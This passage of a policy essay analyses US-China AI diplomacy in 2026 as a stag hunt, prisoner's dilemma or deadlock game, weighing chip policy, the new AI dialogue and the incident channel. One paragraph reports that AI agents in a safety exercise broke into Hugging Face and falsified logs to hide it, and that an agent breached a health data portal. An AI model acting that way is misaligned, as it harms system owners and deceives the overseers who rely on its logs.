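The purpose of the money is less clear. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan called "AI Plus", which aims to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. It set targets of over 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. A country could carry out much of such a plan with existing models. If Beijing mainly wants adoption, it would lose little from mutual restraint at the frontier, and it would fear falling behind alone less than Washington does.

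Official documents also support a more ambitious reading. In 2017 China adopted a national plan to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators usually render this as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would cover an ordinary chatbot. Two years later Xi told the Politburo that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. Some Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, openly aim at general intelligence, but the state doesn't necessarily share that goal.

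China's chip purchases may be better evidence than the documents. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China builds up its own chip industry. A government sprinting for superintelligence would want every good chip it could buy, but China's seems willing to go more slowly now to depend less on the United States later. If 20% of sprinting governments and 60% of patient ones would pass up such chips, seeing few orders favours patience by a likelihood ratio of 3. However, Bessent had reasons to play down the sales, and Beijing may expect Washington to cut off the supply.

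Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing has also courted other countries with open-source AI. Anyone, including American companies, can download and study such models, so a government that wanted to be alone at the frontier would have reason to keep its best ones at home. But a country that is behind gives up less by publishing its models, and it gains customers abroad. Beijing still restricts some transfers. It blocked Meta's purchase of a Chinese-founded AI agent tool, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026).

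China's AI regulations are stricter than America's, but they mostly restrict what companies offer to the public. The 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments for services that could influence public opinion, and exempt research on systems that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. The rules show that the state can control its AI companies and has used this power mainly over content. Beijing can stop its companies more easily than Washington can, so letting them keep developing AI is slightly stronger evidence of what it prefers.

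China's position in the race also affects how it would rank a halt. Suppose both governments fear the technology equally and put a unilateral lead at 3, a mutual race at 2 and falling behind alone at 0. Washington might value mutual restraint at 4 because a halt would keep it in first place, while Beijing might value it at only 1.5. Washington would then have the stag hunt ranking and Beijing the deadlock ranking. A treaty that let China catch up before both stopped could reverse the two rankings.

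### What has the dialogue set up?

The September 2026 exchange was the two countries' first AI dialogue under Trump, though Roytburg describes it as their first ever. Fudan University traces official talks to a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in San Francisco in November 2023. Officials then met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to chip controls, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* compares this precedent with the broader understanding in Shenzhen.

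Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to a new dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed. Their negotiators discussed AI at trade talks in New York on 20 September. After the Washington summit later that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry's account, which Mint reports, matches the American one on both points.

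The channel still lacked basic details two months later. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, the investor Stephen Wu was still asking in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would staff each end of the line. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

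It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as planned. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November and that China promised closer cooperation on it in its summary of the meeting. Press accounts of the summit describe the leaders' conversation but no separate session of the dialogue. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ reports that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

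An incident channel would appeal to a government with any of the three rankings, because it makes a mutual race (P) less dangerous. But in a stag hunt, this also makes restraint slightly harder to reach. If the channel raises P from 2 to 2.5 in the stag hunt table, the trust threshold rises from 67% to 71%, because the government has more to lose by leaving the race alone. The channel could still help on balance if using it made each side trust the other more. Triolo's reporting requirements might also help, since a government that knows what its companies are doing can more easily prove it to others.

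Neither government has publicly proposed a limit on the development of advanced AI, or inspections to check one. Neither has even explained how the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). If all three rankings are equally likely at first, and we use the earlier rough estimates of how often each kind of government would ask for inspectors, the lack of a request by itself puts deadlock at 38%, the prisoner's dilemma at 34% and the stag hunt at 28%.

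That is a small shift, and a private offer would undo it. It might also be too early to ask about inspections, because inspectors need an agreed limit to check. American officials have made inspections politically harder by opposing international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", though inspections between two countries would not require a global body.

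### After the summer's incidents

In the summer of 2026, nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents, built with OpenAI's models, were taking part in a safety exercise. According to VOA, they tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

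For an observer, such incidents are useful because they give both governments a new reason to fear the technology at the same time. Unlike better satellites, they change the payoffs rather than trust. Suppose that they make every outcome in which somebody races worse by the same amount, and leave mutual restraint as it was:

| Loss of value in T, P and S | Stag hunt government holds back if its trust is at least | Prisoner's dilemma government holds back if its trust is at least |
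|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | Never |
| 0.5 | 57% | Never |
| 1.5 | 44% | 80% |

A small fright therefore affects only the stag hunt government, while a large one turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt as well.

Both governments talked more about safety afterwards. In early September Bessent called for guardrails and closer communication between the two countries (IANS, *Trump-Xi talks to address AI guardrails*, 2026), and the incident channel and the accord with companies followed within the month. But neither government announced a limit on its own AI development. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. In November Trump promised to keep pushing for data centres in the United States and to stop American companies from building them abroad. Neither government has adopted a pause,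 despite calls for one from Representative Ansari and others.

This inaction is only weak evidence of a prisoner's dilemma. In the middle row of the table, the incidents lower the trust a stag hunt government needs to stop racing from 67% to 57%. If every level of trust below 67% was equally plausible beforehand for a stag hunt government that was racing, about 14% of such governments would now stop. The other 86% would carry on, as would every prisoner's dilemma government. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.2, which raises the probability of a prisoner's dilemma from 50% to 54%.

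The incidents may even have given a stag hunt government more reason to race. Bessent argued in November that the best defence against attacks by Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. If officials concluded from the break-ins that a country with inferior AI would be helpless, falling behind alone (S) became much worse for them. With T and P down by 0.5 and S down by 2, the trust threshold rises to 70%. Or officials may have seen the break-ins as one company's security failure and thought better controls would prevent another. Either way, a few months is a short time for a government to change course.

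### Whose ranking is it?

Officials within a government may rank the outcomes differently, and their policies don't always show whether they do. In *Actors and Preferences in International Relations* (1999), the political scientist Jeffry Frieden distinguished an actor's preferences, meaning how it ranks possible outcomes, from its strategies, meaning how it tries to get the best outcome it can. Behaviour depends on both, and export controls, subsidies and summits are strategies.

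In the Trump administration, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish. This doesn't necessarily mean that they rank the outcomes differently. They could both most want the same outcome, whether a unilateral lead or mutual restraint, and disagree only about whether sales keep China dependent on American technology or help it catch up.

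Frieden added that a preference in one setting can be a strategy in another. A president may rank a lead in AI first because he thinks it will help his party win elections. In the November midterms, voters in both parties showed they opposed unlimited data centre growth, according to KJZZ. If that opposition became strong enough, a president might start to rank mutual restraint first without changing his mind about China, the technology or what he ultimately wants.

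Companies do most of the racing, which makes the inference even harder. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would compete with one another even if China had no AI industry. The US government "races", in the sense used here, by leaving them alone. To hold back, it would have to pass laws and enforce them against some of the richest companies in the world. A government that is divided, distracted or has never considered the choice therefore races by default, and an outsider can easily mistake this for a decision.

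The November chip rule shows divisions between US agencies. BIS (2026), part of Lutnick's department, announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all. Bessent leads both the Treasury and the talks with China. He is negotiating the incident channel, although his chip policy alone would suggest that he would avoid cooperation.

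Less is visible on the Chinese side. According to Geopolitechs, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's side of the 2024 talks, rather than the agencies that usually handle technical questions of AI governance. In 2026 Bessent's counterpart has been He Lifeng, the vice-premier who runs the trade negotiations. A trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027, and Beijing has a strong interest in renewing it. China's cooperation on AI may therefore reflect its trade policy more than any view about superintelligence.

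American policy has also changed between administrations and within them. Rules from October 2023 did not clearly cover rented computing power. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled chip exports worldwide, and the Trump administration soon announced that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 the Trump administration formally rescinded it, restricted the rental of computing power, and maintained that the 2023 rules had prohibited such rentals all along.

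Both administrations, however, combined chip controls with talks about AI risk. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, advised Trump to continue this mix through targeted dialogue and maximum pressure. The continuity suggests a shared strategy, but a government with any of the three rankings could have adopted it.

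### Four readings of the same record

The case for a prisoner's dilemma is that both governments have agreed only to steps that wouldn't make either give up a lead, such as talking, warning each other about accidents and keeping humans involved in military decisions. Washington has also used its power over chips to widen a lead it already had. The chip controls, the lack of a trial halt, the lack of a request for inspectors and the lack of limits after the incidents each favour the prisoner's dilemma over the stag hunt by about 1.2 to one. Together they would raise its probability from 50% to 67% if they were independent, but they aren't, because one decision to keep racing could produce all four. This reading also doesn't explain why neither government has publicly asked for an agreement with penalties, which would benefit both of them in a prisoner's dilemma.

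Someone who thinks the two governments are in a stag hunt can reply that such distrust is reasonable. The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, while China has seen new American chip controls arrive on the day of a summit. Neither has a proven way to check what the other is training. If each dreads falling behind, it would need to be very sure the other would hold back before doing so itself, and nobody would claim they trust each other that much. It would make sense for them to start with small steps. McGuire sees the dialogue as a possible confidence-building measure, and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. It is harder to explain why neither has publicly offered to stop if the other verifiably did. Such an offer would risk little abroad,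 although it might hurt Trump politically at home.

Deadlock can occur without either government misunderstanding the other. Trump told Fox News after the summit that he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd reports. The AI companies would lose much of that value whether a halt was mutual or one-sided. China's economic plans also depend on better AI, and a halt now would leave it behind. If both governments think the dangers are manageable, they have no reason to want a halt. Deadlock therefore explains the absence of proposals for limits more simply than the other two games do. But neither government has had to turn down a serious, verifiable proposal, as the United States did in 1955. A government that rejects a complete halt might also accept a narrower limit, for example on systems that improve themselves without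 human involvement.

The remaining possibility is that neither government has a settled ranking. American officials discussed guardrails with China in September while Trump was rejecting them in public, and two months later he announced some himself. One department wrote another's chip rule. Perhaps nobody in either capital has had to decide between mutual restraint and a unilateral lead, because no one has offered them that choice. The weakness of this reading is that it fits almost any record, including that of a government with a firm ranking that keeps changing its strategy. Unlike the other readings, though, it predicts that policy will change when the people in charge change, even if China's conduct and the technology stay the same. A new Congress takes office in January 2027, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, says Democrats have signalled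 that they will press the administration for stricter chip controls. Tighter controls would fit the prediction, but they would reveal a ranking only if members also debated what the United States should do if China stopped.
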